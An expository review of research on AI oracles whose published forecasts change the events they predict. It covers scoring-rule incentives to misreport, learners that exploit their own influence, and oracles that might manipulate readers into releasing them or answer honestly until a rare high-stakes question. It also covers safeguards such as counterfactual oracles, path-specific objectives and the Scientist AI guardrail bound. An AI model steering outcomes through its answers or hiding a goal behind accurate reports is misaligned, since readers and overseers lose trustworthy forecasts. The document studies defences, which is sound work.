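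They also show that, under similar conditions, stable and optimal models lie near each other. The distance can still be large when readers react strongly. If f(p) = 0.1 + 0.8p, for example, retraining leads to the self-consistent answer, 0.5. This forecast is exactly correct, but its expected loss of 0.25 is the highest of any possible report. Reporting 0 or 1 would have an expected loss of only 0.1.

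*Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) identifies a range of reaction strengths for which methods that look for stable points converge to a maximum of the loss. Perdomo's 2025 paper proves that a forecaster can pass every bounded calibration test and still explain none of the variation in outcomes.

The case for preferring the self-consistent answer is that readers who plan around a forecast need it to be correct. But a forecast can also be useful because it leads someone to prevent the event it predicts. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives the example of predicting that someone will develop a medical condition so that a doctor can prevent it.

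### How large the misreporting gets

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the firm is not an isolated case. Their Proposition 1 shows that for any strictly proper scoring rule and any probability p* strictly between 0 and 1, there is a reaction function f whose only self-consistent answer is p*, but under which some other report scores higher. This function even dampens the oracle's influence, since its Lipschitz constant L, the largest amount by which f(p) moves per unit of change in p, is below 1.

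The proof starts with the case f(p) = p, where every answer comes true. Some other answer then scores better than p*, because a strictly proper rule never gives its highest expected score to a true forecast in the interior. The proof then shifts f slightly towards p*, so that f(p) = (1 − α)p + αp*. The other answer is no longer exactly true, but if α is small enough, the drop in its expected score is smaller than its original advantage, so it still scores better than p*.

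Theorem 2 applies to a reaction function f drawn at random. If f and the scoring rule are twice continuously differentiable, and the joint distribution of f's value and slope at any point has a bounded density, then with probability 1 no self-consistent answer strictly between 0 and 1 has the highest score.

Intuitively, the inaccuracy of a small misreport lowers the score in proportion to the square of the misreport's size, while the resulting shift in the event's probability changes the score in direct proportion to that size. Honesty can therefore be optimal only if f is flat at that point or the scoring rule favours neither outcome there, as with the quadratic score at 1/2. Under the theorem's assumptions, both coincidences have probability zero. The assumptions also exclude forecasts that nobody acts on, for which f is flat everywhere and honest reporting is still best. The theorem does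 not establish how large the error is.

That size has an upper bound, which for two outcomes and the quadratic score is

|p − f(p)| ≤ L × |p − 1/2|,

where p is the best-scoring report. If L is below 1, the report also lies within L/(1 − L) × |p − 1/2| of the self-consistent answer. The firm reaches both limits exactly. With L = 0.4 and p = 0 they are 0.2 and 1/3, the same as the actual errors.

Misreporting therefore stays small when readers barely react, or when the best report is close to 50%. If L is 0.05, the error cannot exceed 2.5 percentage points. This bound is hard to use because L depends on the readers, and the paper assumes that the oracle knows f but the people asking do not.

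A different scoring rule can reduce the error further. For two outcomes and a known L, Oesterheld and colleagues construct proper rules that keep the error below any chosen level, using penalties that grow exponentially with the reported probability. To keep the error within one percentage point when L is 0.4, a rule of this kind has to penalise a mistake near 2/3 almost 800 times as heavily as the same mistake near 1/2, so a model trained on it might be much worse at forecasting events near 50%. They prove that every rule with such a guarantee must penalise the same mistake very differently at different probabilities, and that for three outcomes no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

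In the paper's two-outcome simulations, which give some idea of typical errors, f was a straight line, like the firm's. For slopes up to 0.5, the largest error across all positions of the self-consistent answer matched the bound. For steeper lines the errors shrank again, because f approaches the line on which every report comes true.

The researchers generated 1,000 random linear reaction functions for five outcomes and obtained results for 948. The average distance between the reported and the actual distribution was 0.10, and in a quarter of the runs it exceeded 0.138. The error was only loosely related to the strength of influence (a correlation of 0.31), and the position of the self-consistent answer mattered more. These results show that substantial errors arise easily, but not how often an actual oracle would make them, because random matrices are not a sample of real audiences.

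### Several answers that all come true

If L is below 1, there is exactly one self-consistent answer. With stronger reactions there can be several. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) gives the example of a founder who asks an oracle how likely her startup is to succeed. Her investors will also read the answer, and it will affect how much money the startup gets and how hard everyone works. If the oracle announces 0.1, 0.8 or 0.9, the chance of success becomes the number it announced, though 0.8 is unstable.

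Each of the three answers would be accurate if given, so accuracy can't determine which one the oracle gives. A scoring rule can narrow the choice, but for reasons unrelated to the startup. The expected quadratic loss of a true forecast p is p(1 − p), which is 0.09 for an answer of 0.1, 0.16 for 0.8 and 0.09 for 0.9. The answer 0.8 scores worst because it leaves the most uncertainty about the outcome. The other two tie, although the startup would probably fail after one and probably succeed after the other. Oesterheld and colleagues observe that the best-scoring self-consistent answer to a two-outcome question is always either the highest or the lowest. A small asymmetry in the scoring rule would be enough to break the tie, and so to determine whether the startup is likely to succeed.

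With retraining, the outcome can instead depend on whatever determined the first forecast. If the chance of success rises smoothly with the forecast, retraining lowers the forecast round by round to 0.1 when it starts slightly below 0.8, and raises it to 0.9 when it starts slightly above.

Heitzig worries that any rule for picking among self-consistent answers gives the oracle discretion, which a capable system could learn to use for its own ends, such as making the world easier to predict. He doesn't object to the influence itself, since people consult an oracle in order to act on its answers.

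A bank-run example from Oesterheld and colleagues shows how badly this can go. A newspaper's AI forecasts the probability of a run, and depositors react according to

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The self-consistent answers are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. Reporting 0.1 would be accurate and would leave the bank fairly safe, with an expected quadratic loss of 0.09. Lowering the report to about 0.03 would reduce the loss to 0.078. But an oracle that maximised its score would announce that a run is certain, because a run would then follow with a probability of 94.6%, and the expected loss would be only 0.054.

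This kind of multiplicity arises only if readers follow the forecast, at least over some range. Palacio-Vera distinguishes "trackers", who do what they expect others to do, as in a bank run, from "hermits", who do the opposite, like drivers avoiding a road where they expect a traffic jam. If hermits dominate, f falls as p rises, so it can equal p at only one point. Palacio-Vera finds that if everyone is a tracker and fully believes the forecaster, a public prediction can be correct even where a correct private one is impossible, because the announcement determines what people expect.

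### Learning systems that exploit the feedback

Whether training produces systems that pursue the possible gains described so far for an oracle is an empirical question. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) ran some of the early experiments in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. Auto-induced distributional shift is their term for a change in a system's inputs that the system's own behaviour causes.

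An incentive for a behaviour is called "present" if the behaviour would improve performance, and "hidden" if the learner would not learn the behaviour even with unlimited capacity and training. The graphical criteria for causal influence diagrams test only whether an incentive is present. A harmless-looking change to the training method can reveal a hidden incentive.

In one test, a learner predicts two random numbers that average zero, so the best guess for each is 0. But guessing more than 0.5 for one of them removes all the variation from the other at the next step, so the learner can make a later prediction easy by accepting a small error now. Learners trained by ordinary gradient descent did not use this strategy.

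The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of learners from the best fifth. Large populations often learned to make the error, even though the loss function was the same as before.

In another test, an agent played a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting raised the immediate reward by 0.5 and lowered the next reward by 1. The training objective counted only the immediate reward, so it favored defection. Agents nearly always defected without population-based training, but population-based training often led them to cooperate, especially when populations were large and replacement was frequent.

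Replacement may lead to cooperation because it selects for performance over a longer period than the learner considers, but agents also cooperated when replacement happened after every step. Krueger and colleagues suggest that selection was responding to a correlation: an agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated just before, and so is receiving the reward for that.

To check this, they tried Q-learning with no population and no weight on future rewards. In three of five runs, it kept cooperating 80–90% of the time. Its value estimates conditioned on the action rather than intervening on it, so the action counted as evidence about a state it could no longer affect.

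They also simulated a news recommender whose users grow more interested in whatever they see and leave if they dislike it. Over 20 runs, population-based training made the recommender more accurate sooner and moved users' interests faster and further than ordinary training did. Among learners with less than 60% accuracy, however, it caused less shift than ordinary training, so only the more accurate learners seem to have exploited their influence on users' interests.

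The drift was built into the simulation, and the finding is that the training method increased it. Moving learners between copies of the environment, so that none could benefit from its own earlier influence, largely fixed the problem in the two simple tests but did not work well for the recommender.

The models were very small, and in the prisoner's dilemma the whole policy was a single number. The experiments show that a learner can start exploiting feedback without any change to its objective, but they are weak evidence about how a large model trained to forecast would behave.

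More recent research on performative prediction mostly has a different aim. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes the field as a search for algorithms whose models do well on the distributions they bring about. Reporting 0 for the firm is a success by that standard.

Two other papers are relevant to whether anyone would notice the feedback. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) uses interventions to detect whether outcomes depend on the predictions made about them, which amounts to testing whether f is flat. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) analyses predictions that affect both the people in a sample, such as an app's existing users, and the wider population. In the worst case, the sample's response makes the predictions true while the population's response makes them false. An oracle could then have an excellent record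 among its current readers that is a poor guide to its accuracy for everyone else.

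## Rewarding an oracle only for answers nobody reads

An oracle can gain from a misleading forecast only if somebody reads the forecast before it is scored. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes a counterfactual oracle, which is rewarded only for answers that nobody reads. People read its other answers, which earn no reward.

They assume the worst about the oracle. It may be arbitrarily intelligent, and at least one of its possible answers would manipulate its readers into releasing it, which would bring it the highest possible reward. A reward-maximising oracle would give that answer to every question. Hiding every answer would remove the danger but make the oracle useless, so they hide a small random share:

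1. Someone asks about a quantity F, such as a company's share price in three months, and the oracle gives an answer o.
2. A random draw determines whether an "erasure event" E happens.
3. If E does not happen, the oracle gets a reward of 0 and shuts down. Only then do people read the answer.
4. If E happens, nobody ever reads the answer. An automatic system records it, waits for the true value of F and pays the oracle according to a proper scoring rule S(F, o).

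The reward is R' = I_E R, where R is the score S(F, o) and I_E equals 1 if the erasure happens and 0 if it does not. Its expected value is

P(E) × E[S(F, o) given E].

The answer has no effect on P(E), so the oracle maximises its expected score in the erased cases. In those cases nobody has read o, so o cannot affect F, and E[F given E, o] is the same as E[F given E]. McCarthy's assumption that a forecast does not influence the event now holds by construction. With the quadratic score −(F − o)², the expected score in the erased cases is

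−(o − E[F given E])² − Var(F given E).

The variance at the end corresponds to the term q(1 − q) for yes-or-no events. The oracle can no longer reduce it by influencing the outcome, so its best answer is o = E[F given E], the forecast for the case where nobody reads the answer. The manipulative answer no longer increases the oracle's reward, because it affects the outcome only if someone reads it, and the oracle gets no reward in that case.

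This depends on the oracle not knowing, when it answers, whether the answer will be erased. If it knew that people would read the answer, it would earn 0 whatever it said and have no reason to be accurate. It must also be unable to influence the draw. Under the quadratic score an erased answer earns at most 0, so an oracle that could rig the draw would do best to have people read every answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke also require each question to be a separate episode with its own reward, though a trained system may still take later episodes into account.

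### What the firm's lenders would read

The invented firm from the previous section has a 10% chance of failing if nobody publishes a forecast and a chance of 0.2 + 0.4p after a published forecast of p. In erased cases only the 10% matters, so the counterfactual oracle's expected reward is

−P(E) × [(p − 0.1)² + 0.09],

and it reports 10%. Once lenders read this, the chance of failure is 24%.

An oracle scored on its published answers would report 0, and the firm would fail 20% of the time. The counterfactual oracle's answer is closer to what happens after it is published (14 percentage points off instead of 20), but that is a coincidence of the numbers in this example. The counterfactual oracle's advantage is that it didn't choose its answer for its effect on the lenders. The answer still affects them, and here that more than doubles the firm's risk.

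Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies, which ranged from 0 to 25 when nobody saw the prediction. When a prediction was published, the company earned 70% of its original profit plus 60% of the predicted profit. The network learned only from cases where its prediction was erased, and its error in those cases fell to zero. Its error on published predictions remained, and more training would not remove it. For example, if a company would have earned 6 and the network publishes 6, the company earns 7.8. The network would have had to publish 10.5 for its prediction to be correct.

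The firm's 10% figure also assumes that lenders never learn that somebody consulted an oracle. If news of an erased forecast alarmed them as much as a forecast of zero does, the firm would fail in 20% of erased cases and the oracle would report 20%. The oracle predicts what happens after an erasure, which may differ from what would have happened if nobody had consulted it.

For the same reason, Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against asking a second oracle the same question after the first oracle's answer is erased. The first oracle would anticipate this and forecast a world in which people read the second oracle's answer.

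This can happen even if nobody breaks the rule. Suppose two banks each run a counterfactual oracle on the firm, with independent and rare erasures, and lenders react to whichever forecast they see. When one oracle is scored, lenders have nearly always read the other's forecast. Each oracle therefore learns to report 0.2 plus 0.4 times the other's answer, and both end up reporting 1/3. If the banks used the same random draw to decide erasures, both oracles would report 10% again.

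### One design in two kinds of diagram

Everitt and colleagues describe the counterfactual oracle as a training procedure with two modes. After the user submits a question, a biased coin toss selects the mode.

- In read mode, people read the answer and the reward is 0 whatever happens. The reward is constant, so no arrow leads into it.
- In reward mode, nobody reads the answer. A machine later compares it with the outcome and pays 1 or −1. No arrow leads from the answer to the world state.

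An instrumental control incentive on the world state requires the path answer → world state → reward. Read mode has only the first of these two arrows and reward mode has only the second, so the incentive is absent in both modes.

This is visible only if each mode has its own diagram. A single diagram with the coin as a chance node would contain both arrows, because each is active for one result of the toss. The graphical criterion would then allow an incentive that the oracle does not have.

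In their paper on safety frameworks, Everitt and colleagues draw the design as a twin network, a standard diagram for questions about what would have happened. It contains two copies of the world, one actual and one counterfactual, and people read the answer only in the actual one. The reward depends on the answer and the counterfactual world state. An arrow still runs from the answer to the actual world state, but nothing leads from there to the reward, so the oracle no longer has an incentive to make self-fulfilling prophecies.

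The twin network defines the objective, and the two modes are a way of training for it. The distinction matters because when people read an answer, nobody can observe what would have happened if they hadn't. If lenders read the 10% forecast and the firm failed, the chance that it would have failed anyway depends on assumptions about the noise, as in the earlier bankruptcy example. The chance is about 42% if the same random draw applies with and without the forecast, and 10% if the two draws are independent.

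The oracle's best answer is 10% under either assumption, because it answers before anyone knows the firm's fate and both assumptions give a 10% risk of failure without the forecast. The ambiguity would matter only for working out the reward for an answer that people had read. Erasure avoids this by actually leaving some answers unread. Because the draw is random, the erased cases are a fair sample, and conditioning on E gives the same result as intervening to hide the answer. If analysts instead erased the answers they found least interesting, the oracle would learn from a sample biased towards uninteresting firms.

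The designer therefore needs very little causal knowledge, and doesn't have to know how lenders react or even that lenders are the ones who react. The method works as long as erased answers reach nobody, the draw is random and the oracle cannot corrupt the scoring.

### Questions that are costly or slow to erase

Every erasure deprives somebody of an answer they wanted, which could do serious harm if the question was whether a disease outbreak is coming. Making erasures rarer withholds fewer answers but slows the learning, since the oracle gets no feedback on answers that people read. If one answer in 100 is erased, 500 scored answers require about 50,000 questions. Armstrong and O'Rourke allow many questions to share a single erasure, with a reward equal to the sum of the scores, which helps when the answers are easy to check.

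Checking the oracle's answers can be the larger expense. Its published answers are only as good as the scoring of its hidden ones, so asking whether a medical treatment works is informative only if somebody really tests the treatment after an answer is erased.

The test must also not depend on the oracle's answer. Suppose a hospital asks which of 50 treatments is best, and the automatic system tries whichever one the oracle names. The answer then affects patients even though no human has read it, which restores the path from answer through world to reward. To avoid this, the hospital would have to test treatments on a schedule fixed beforehand. The design therefore suits forecasts much better than recommendations.

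Some outcomes take too long to arrive. Everitt and colleagues give the example of asking how to ensure a healthy climate in 100 years. Following the advice for a century before giving the reward would be far too slow for training, and bad advice would do great damage in the meantime. One alternative they describe is debate, in which two systems argue for rival proposals and the one that convinces the user gets the reward. Debate takes hours instead of a century, but the reward depends directly on what a reader comes to believe, a dependence the counterfactual oracle was meant to avoid.

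Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, is for answers that people always read. It can choose only from a list of answers that its designers consider safe, such as "yes" and "no", or all messages too short to manipulate anyone. It can still make some recommendations. For example, a funder can ask which research project to support, fund both the oracle's choice and a random one, and reward the oracle for the difference in their results. The oracle can still pick a self-fulfilling answer from the list, so the best questions are those whose top answer is the same whether or not anyone hears it. Two oracles could also answer a question with 1,024 possible answers by supplying five bits each, but the combined message might be dangerous even if five bits are safe. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore allow this only if somebody can check and reward the first half before the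 second oracle runs.

### Erasing the answer only in a model

To avoid the drawbacks of real erasures, an oracle could simulate them instead. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) builds such an oracle. The oracle uses a learned model of how the world responds to whatever appears on its screen to construct a "planning world" in which people always see a blank screen. It finds the answer that would score best as a prediction of that planning world, then displays it on the real screen, so people can read every answer. In the planning world, the answer affects only its own score, so the oracle gains nothing by choosing a manipulative one.

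The difficulty now lies in the learned model, which has to predict how people behave when the screen is blank, even though its records contain no blank screens. In the firm's case, a model that has seen only published forecasts would learn the line 0.2 + 0.4p, on which the risk is never below 20%. It might treat a blank screen as a forecast of zero and report 20%, when the true baseline is 10%, and nothing in the records would reveal the mistake.

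Holtman offers two remedies. One is to blank the real screen occasionally at random, as an exploratory action, which is how he interprets Armstrong and O'Rourke's erasures. The other is to learn from occasions when people received an answer to an unrelated question, since a forecast of next month's rainfall contains no more information about the firm than a blank screen does. The second remedy doesn't require blanking the screen, but it assumes that lenders respond to irrelevant answers in the same way as to silence. Holtman's designer therefore needs a model that correctly predicts the effect of blanking the screen, whereas erasure training actually blanks it.

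The question itself can also assume the erasure. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) suggest asking their proposed non-agentic "Scientist AI" for the probability of an event on the assumption that its output is immediately deleted. They warn that if this assumption contradicts the training data, the conditional probability is undefined and any number could appear valid. Holtman's blank screens pose a milder version of this problem, because they don't appear in the records but don't contradict them either.

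### Removing some effects and keeping others

All of these oracles ignore every effect of their answers. An agent that has to act in the world can't ignore all its effects, because a delivery robot rewarded as if its movements had no effects would have no reason to move. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) lets the designer choose which effects count. It divides the environment into ordinary variables and "delicate" ones. A delicate variable, such as a person's political beliefs, is one that is hard to specify a good reward for and easy to harm through deliberate influence.

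Let a be the agent's action, ā a default action and Z the delicate variables. The agent maximises the expected value of

U(a, Z(ā)),

the utility that would result if it took action a while the delicate variables developed as they would have after ā. Effects that run through Z drop out of the objective and the others remain. No path then leads from the action through Z to utility, so there is no instrumental control incentive on Z.

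The counterfactual oracle is the special case in which the action a is the answer, the default ā is to give no answer, and Z is the whole world state. U(a, Z(ā)) is then the answer's score in the world where nobody reads it, as in the twin network.

In one illustration, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1. The short way earns 10, but a person is standing on it, and an ordinary agent pushes the person into the river to get past. The person's position is the delicate variable. An agent that evaluates its actions as if the person stayed on the path gains nothing by pushing, so it goes the long way. This agent won't use the person's position as a means, but it still responds to changes in it. If it sometimes acts at random and accidentally knocks the person into the river, it then takes the short way.

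To apply the method, a designer has to identify the relevant variables, draw the arrows between them, decide which variables are delicate and estimate how these would have developed by default. Farquhar and colleagues give three ways to make the estimate:

- simulate what would happen under a trusted default policy, which they consider the most principled;
- apply a rule for how the delicate variables usually change;
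- freeze the variables at their starting values.

Experiments alone cannot always supply the estimate. They fail when one variable lies on both a path the designer keeps and a path the designer removes. Suppose the firm's managers read the oracle's forecast and cut costs, and its lenders notice the cuts and lose confidence. A designer who wants to count the effect of the cost-cutting but not the lenders' reaction needs to know how the firm would fare if it cut costs while its lenders behaved as if it had not. No experiment on the actual firm can show this without further assumptions. Complete erasure avoids the problem because it removes every path.

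Side effects can remain, as they did with the redesigned recommender described earlier. Farquhar and colleagues call a variable "stable" if actions that are not aimed at it are unlikely to do harm, and their method gives safe results only for stable variables. They tested it on Krueger and colleagues' simulated news recommender, with users' interests as the delicate variable. Over 100 runs, all three ways of estimating the default slowed the drift in interests without a meaningful loss of accuracy. The interests still drifted, as they did to some extent even when the recommendations were completely random. Krueger and colleagues' own remedy, moving learners between copies of the environment, reduced the drift at first but increased it later.

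The firm is unstable in this sense. Publishing a forecast of 10% raises the risk to 24%, even though nobody designed the forecast to do harm. For such cases, Bengio and colleagues suggest that a second copy of the system, with no say in what the answer is, assess whether revealing it would cause harm. This might stop publication of the firm's forecast, but the second copy would have to predict the lenders' reaction, which erasure training does not require.

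### The wrong-world objection

Heitzig objects to the whole approach because a reader of the answer knows that the premise "nobody reads this answer" is false, and knew it would be false when asking the question. If the outcome depends on what readers believe, the answer describes a situation they are not in. In his example of the startup founder, the chance of success is 40% if the oracle says nothing. A counterfactual oracle would tell her 40%, and her chance would then fall to about 31%. Similarly, a lender who relies on the 10% forecast for the firm takes on a risk of 24%.

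Heitzig is right about questions like the lender's. The lender wants to know what will happen to this loan, which depends partly on how the other lenders react. A lender who knew the reaction function could correct the published 10% to 24%, but would have to keep the correction private, because publishing it would raise the risk again. Making the correction also requires knowing how readers react, which the design was supposed to make unnecessary.

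For other questions, people want exactly the baseline. Holtman points out that when people ask an oracle to identify future risks, they want self-defeating prophecies. In the earlier example, the government rescues a firm once the published risk reaches 50%, which cuts the chance of failure from 90% to 10%. If the risk is also 90% when nobody publishes anything, a counterfactual oracle reports 90%, the government steps in and the risk falls to 10%. The 90% forecast no longer matches the actual risk, but it gave the risk without a rescue, which is what the government needed to know.

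The baseline is also the right answer when the oracle is standing in for human work. *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!*, a post announcing the winners of a competition for questions to put to an oracle, awards the counterfactual prize for suggestions to ask what humans would have achieved if they had done the work themselves. For example, a laboratory could ask for the paper its researchers would write over the next year. If the answer is erased, the researchers spend the year writing the paper, and the automatic system compares the two texts. Otherwise, they read the oracle's version at once. It is still useful even though that year of work won't happen, because the purpose of asking was to save them the year.

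So the objection limits the range of questions more than it defeats the design. But the excluded questions are important, because people often consult forecasts about markets, epidemics or elections to plan around what everyone else will do after seeing them. For these questions, Heitzig wants an answer that is still correct once people have read it, and *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) has the same goal. Under certain conditions on how readers react, Heitzig's proposed answer still includes the baseline, as one end of an interval whose other end is a self-consistent answer. For the firm, this interval would run from 10% to 33%.

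## Answers that stay true after they are read

Two proposals from 2026 aim to produce answers that stay true after everyone has read them, without giving the oracle a reason to steer its readers. In Bengio and colleagues' Scientist AI, a separate program looks for a number that remains correct after publication. Heitzig's oracle publishes a set of probabilities determined by a rule fixed in advance.

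The invented firm, whose only self-consistent forecast is 1/3, will again serve as a test.

### Separating prediction from publication

The trained part of the Scientist AI, called the Predictor, is an oracle. It takes a statement y and some assumptions x and returns a probability Q(y | x). Training pushes Q towards a Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that result from conditioning a prior on data. The prior covers every causal model expressible in words, mathematics or code, and favours short ones. The dataset stays fixed during training, and the training loss is zero only if Q matches the posterior on every question.

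The data needs preparation because people write to persuade, entertain or sell, and a network trained to continue their text may learn to do the same. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe a remedy they call contextualisation, which attributes each claim to its source. For example, the false claim "The Sun revolves around the Earth" becomes the true statement that Ptolemy wrote this. The oracle trains on the attributed version and has to infer how likely the claim itself is to be true. Users then ask about the claim rather than about what somebody would say.

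A published answer can affect the world, so the design gives it a variable separate from Q and treats setting that variable as an intervention. An oracle that conditioned on its own forecast of 60% might treat the forecast as evidence that the firm's finances are weak. Under do(answer = 0.6), the forecast changes only the oracle's beliefs about the effects of publishing it, such as how lenders will behave.

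For the firm, an accurate oracle would give

Q(failure | do(answer = q)) = 0.2 + 0.4q and Q(failure | do(no answer)) = 0.1.

Nothing is circular yet, since the posterior has one answer to each of these hypothetical questions. The circle appears only when something has to determine which q to publish. Bengio and colleagues require that

q = Q(y | x, do(answer = q)),

so the published number must equal the probability that the oracle gives after taking the publication into account. For the firm, this is 1/3.

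A surrounding program called the "scaffold", rather than the oracle, solves this equation. When there are several solutions, as with the startup whose chance of success becomes 10%, 80% or 90%, whichever of these the oracle announces, the scaffold must choose by explicit criteria that people can audit. For example, it could prefer the answer with the lowest predicted probability of harm.

If no number satisfies the equation, the scaffold can publish the one that comes closest. In the earlier rescue example, where the firm's risk drops from 90% to 10% once the forecast reaches 50%, the closest number is 50%, which is 40 percentage points above the resulting risk. A lender could hardly use that forecast for planning, so publishing nothing would probably be better.

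The same oracle can also report the baseline, because "no answer" is one of the interventions it has to evaluate. But unlike a counterfactual oracle, it needs the entire reaction function.

Fornasiere and colleagues propose asking the oracle during training what the probability would be if it output q, for many values of q. They call evaluating these questions accurately an open problem. It is difficult because records cover only what happened after the forecast that somebody actually published. If the oracle wrongly estimated the firm's risk as 0.2 + 0.5q, the scaffold would publish 40% and the true risk would be 36%. Bengio and colleagues suggest staging small cases in which predictions affect outcomes and adding the results to the data.

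### Training without feedback from consequences

None of this helps if training teaches the oracle to steer its readers. The Scientist AI's training must therefore be consequence-invariant, meaning that no training signal depends on what the system's deployed answers caused or might cause. This applies to the loss, the update rule and the choice among saved versions of the network.

This excludes both reinforcement learning on outcomes and keeping whichever saved version made the smallest errors after deployment. The second exclusion matters because selection among learners was enough to make them exploit their own influence in Krueger and colleagues' experiments with population-based training.

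The oracle still learns about the consequences of forecasts. Training penalises it when its estimate of a forecast's effect differs from the posterior, but not for the effect itself. If lenders read a forecast about a firm and the firm then fails, the failure can enter a larger dataset for a later training run. Within a single run, the loss depends only on the oracle's answers and on data fixed beforehand. A causal influence diagram of that run therefore has no path from an answer through the world to the loss, so the oracle has no instrumental control incentive on the world.

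Bengio and colleagues also give a formal definition, which uses symmetries of the future. Let σ be a reshuffling of all possible worlds that leaves the past alone and preserves the prior probability of every event. Swapping heads and tails in every future toss of a fair coin is an example. Let σy be the statement y after the swap, and let σQ be the oracle that answers each question as Q would answer the swapped question. The definition has three parts:

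- An oracle Q is consequence-invariant if Q(y | x) = Q(σy | σx) for every such σ and every question.
- A loss J is consequence-invariant if J(Q) = J(σQ) for every oracle Q and every such σ.
- A training process is consequence-invariant if it is exactly as likely to turn σQ into σQ′ as to turn Q into Q′.

The posterior is consequence-invariant because it depends only on the prior and the data, and σ changes neither. A newly initialised network is almost certainly not consequence-invariant, since its random errors are lopsided. The design therefore requires the loss and the training process to be consequence-invariant, but not the oracle at every stage of training.

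A loss that rewards particular outcomes is not invariant. Suppose two oracles predict equally well, but one has a lower loss only because its answers make heads more likely. Swapping heads and tails should then give the other oracle the lower loss. But under an invariant loss, each oracle's loss is the same before and after the swap, so their ranking cannot reverse.

An example in the paper shows how an oracle could steer an outcome while making only correct forecasts. A marker on a number line moves one step left or right each turn. The oracle publishes the probability of a step to the right, and any number it publishes from 1/4 to 3/4 becomes the true probability. The oracle could then drive the marker to position 5 by announcing 3/4 whenever the marker is to the left of 5 and 1/4 whenever it is to the right.

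A consequence-invariant oracle cannot drive the marker to 5. Reflecting the line about 0 is an allowed reshuffling, so the oracle must give a step right at position 3 the same probability as a step left at −3. To drive the marker to 5, it would have to push the marker right from both positions.

An invariant oracle could still drive the marker to 0, because the reflection leaves 0 unchanged. The reflection is allowed only because the example assumes a prior that treats all published forecasts alike. In other cases, the protection the definition gives depends on how many symmetries the future has, which Bengio and colleagues do not analyse.

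The formal definition may offer the firm little protection. Failure and survival have different probabilities, so no allowed reshuffling swaps them, and the definition does not by itself stop an oracle from favouring one over the other. Preventing that depends on the practical rule about training signals. Bengio and colleagues argue that the formal property implies the practical rule for one central kind of violation, but they leave the exact relationship open. They also concede that the formal property is hard to certify by observing a system's behaviour.

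### A bound on the chance of a dangerous oracle

No real network will match the posterior exactly, and a harmful combination of the errors left after training could look much like a hidden goal. Bengio and colleagues therefore try to bound the probability that training produces an oracle with such a combination.

The bound assumes a guardrail. The designers specify a harmful event H. Before publishing the answer q, the scaffold queries the oracle for how much publication would raise the log-odds of H compared with giving no answer, and it withholds q if the increase reaches a threshold.

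Let H be the failure of the firm. The odds of failure are 1 to 9 without a forecast and 1 to 2 after a published forecast of 1/3. Publication multiplies the odds by 4.5, which adds about 1.5 to the log-odds, so the guardrail blocks the forecast at any threshold below 1.5. The guardrail is needed because the firm fails more often after the accurate forecast than after the lower forecasts that the other oracle designs would publish.

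An oracle counts as dangerous if its answers, over a whole deployment with the guardrail in place, raise the log-odds of H by more than a chosen limit compared with publishing nothing. Now sort all possible oracles into narrow bands by their training loss. The bound has two factors:

- R_shell is the largest share of dangerous oracles in any band when the networks still have their random starting values.
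- C_bad is the largest factor by which training increases the dangerous share within a band.

The theorem states that, at every step of training, the probability of having a dangerous oracle is at most C_bad × R_shell.

Within each band, the dangerous share during training is at most C_bad times the share at the start, which is at most R_shell. Averaging over the bands gives the result. The bound is useful only if the product of these two factors is small. If at most one oracle in a billion is dangerous at the start and training multiplies this share by at most 1,000, the bound is one in a million. If training could multiply it by a billion, the bound would be 1 and would guarantee nothing.

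R_shell may be small because serious harm takes many coordinated errors. Suppose the oracle checks the replies of a mental-health chatbot, and severe harm to 100 users would require it to approve 100 bad replies to each of them. If 1% of the oracles in a band made any given one of these 10,000 errors, and the errors were independent, the dangerous share would be 10^(−20,000).

Bengio and colleagues present this number only as an illustration, and their theorem does not assume that errors are independent. This matters because a single false belief, such as that emotional dependence on a chatbot is harmless, could produce all 10,000 errors at once. They allow for this kind of failure in their appendix, where they note that dangerous oracles may be common if the harmful errors barely affect the loss. Their design therefore requires questions about harm to have at least a minimum weight in training,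 so that such errors have a larger effect on the loss.

C_bad should be small under consequence-invariant training, because such training receives no signal that identifies the dangerous oracles. It could favour them only if they happened to correlate with something it does respond to, such as gradient size. Nobody has measured how strong these correlations are in a real network.

The forum post *some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist* gives a reason to expect the opposite. It argues that the model that best predicts the data is likely to be a consequentialist, a system that chooses its outputs for their effects, because consequentialists are more general than collections of heuristics. If that is right, low-loss bands could contain many such systems from the start, which might make R_shell large. Training might also favour them for their generality, which would increase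 C_bad.

Bengio and colleagues respond to a similar worry about hidden optimisers. They argue that such an optimiser would either show up in the explanations the system generates for its estimates or depart from the posterior on many questions about harm, which would raise its loss. This reply is reasonable for harms that need thousands of errors but much weaker for harms that need only a few, because an oracle could answer honestly until a rare high-stakes question arrived, then answer dishonestly with almost no increase in loss. By design, the safety argument does not cover harms that a single ordinary mistake could cause.

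Researchers could test the claim that R_shell is small by training oracles from many random starting points and searching a narrow loss band for dangerous ones. Finding many would refute the claim, but finding none would not prove it.

The argument also requires the guardrail to work when the oracle is perfect. Each answer might pass the test even though the answers' combined effect is large. If 1,000 answers each added 0.01 to the log-odds of the same harm, they would add 10 in total, multiplying the odds by about 22,000. Bengio and colleagues say that designers must check or assume, for each deployment, that this does not happen.

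A weaker result does not require C_bad to be small. With enough computation, Q approaches the posterior, and the risk of the guarded system approaches its risk with a perfect oracle. This result still requires an adequate guardrail, and it guarantees nothing about the intermediate networks produced during training.

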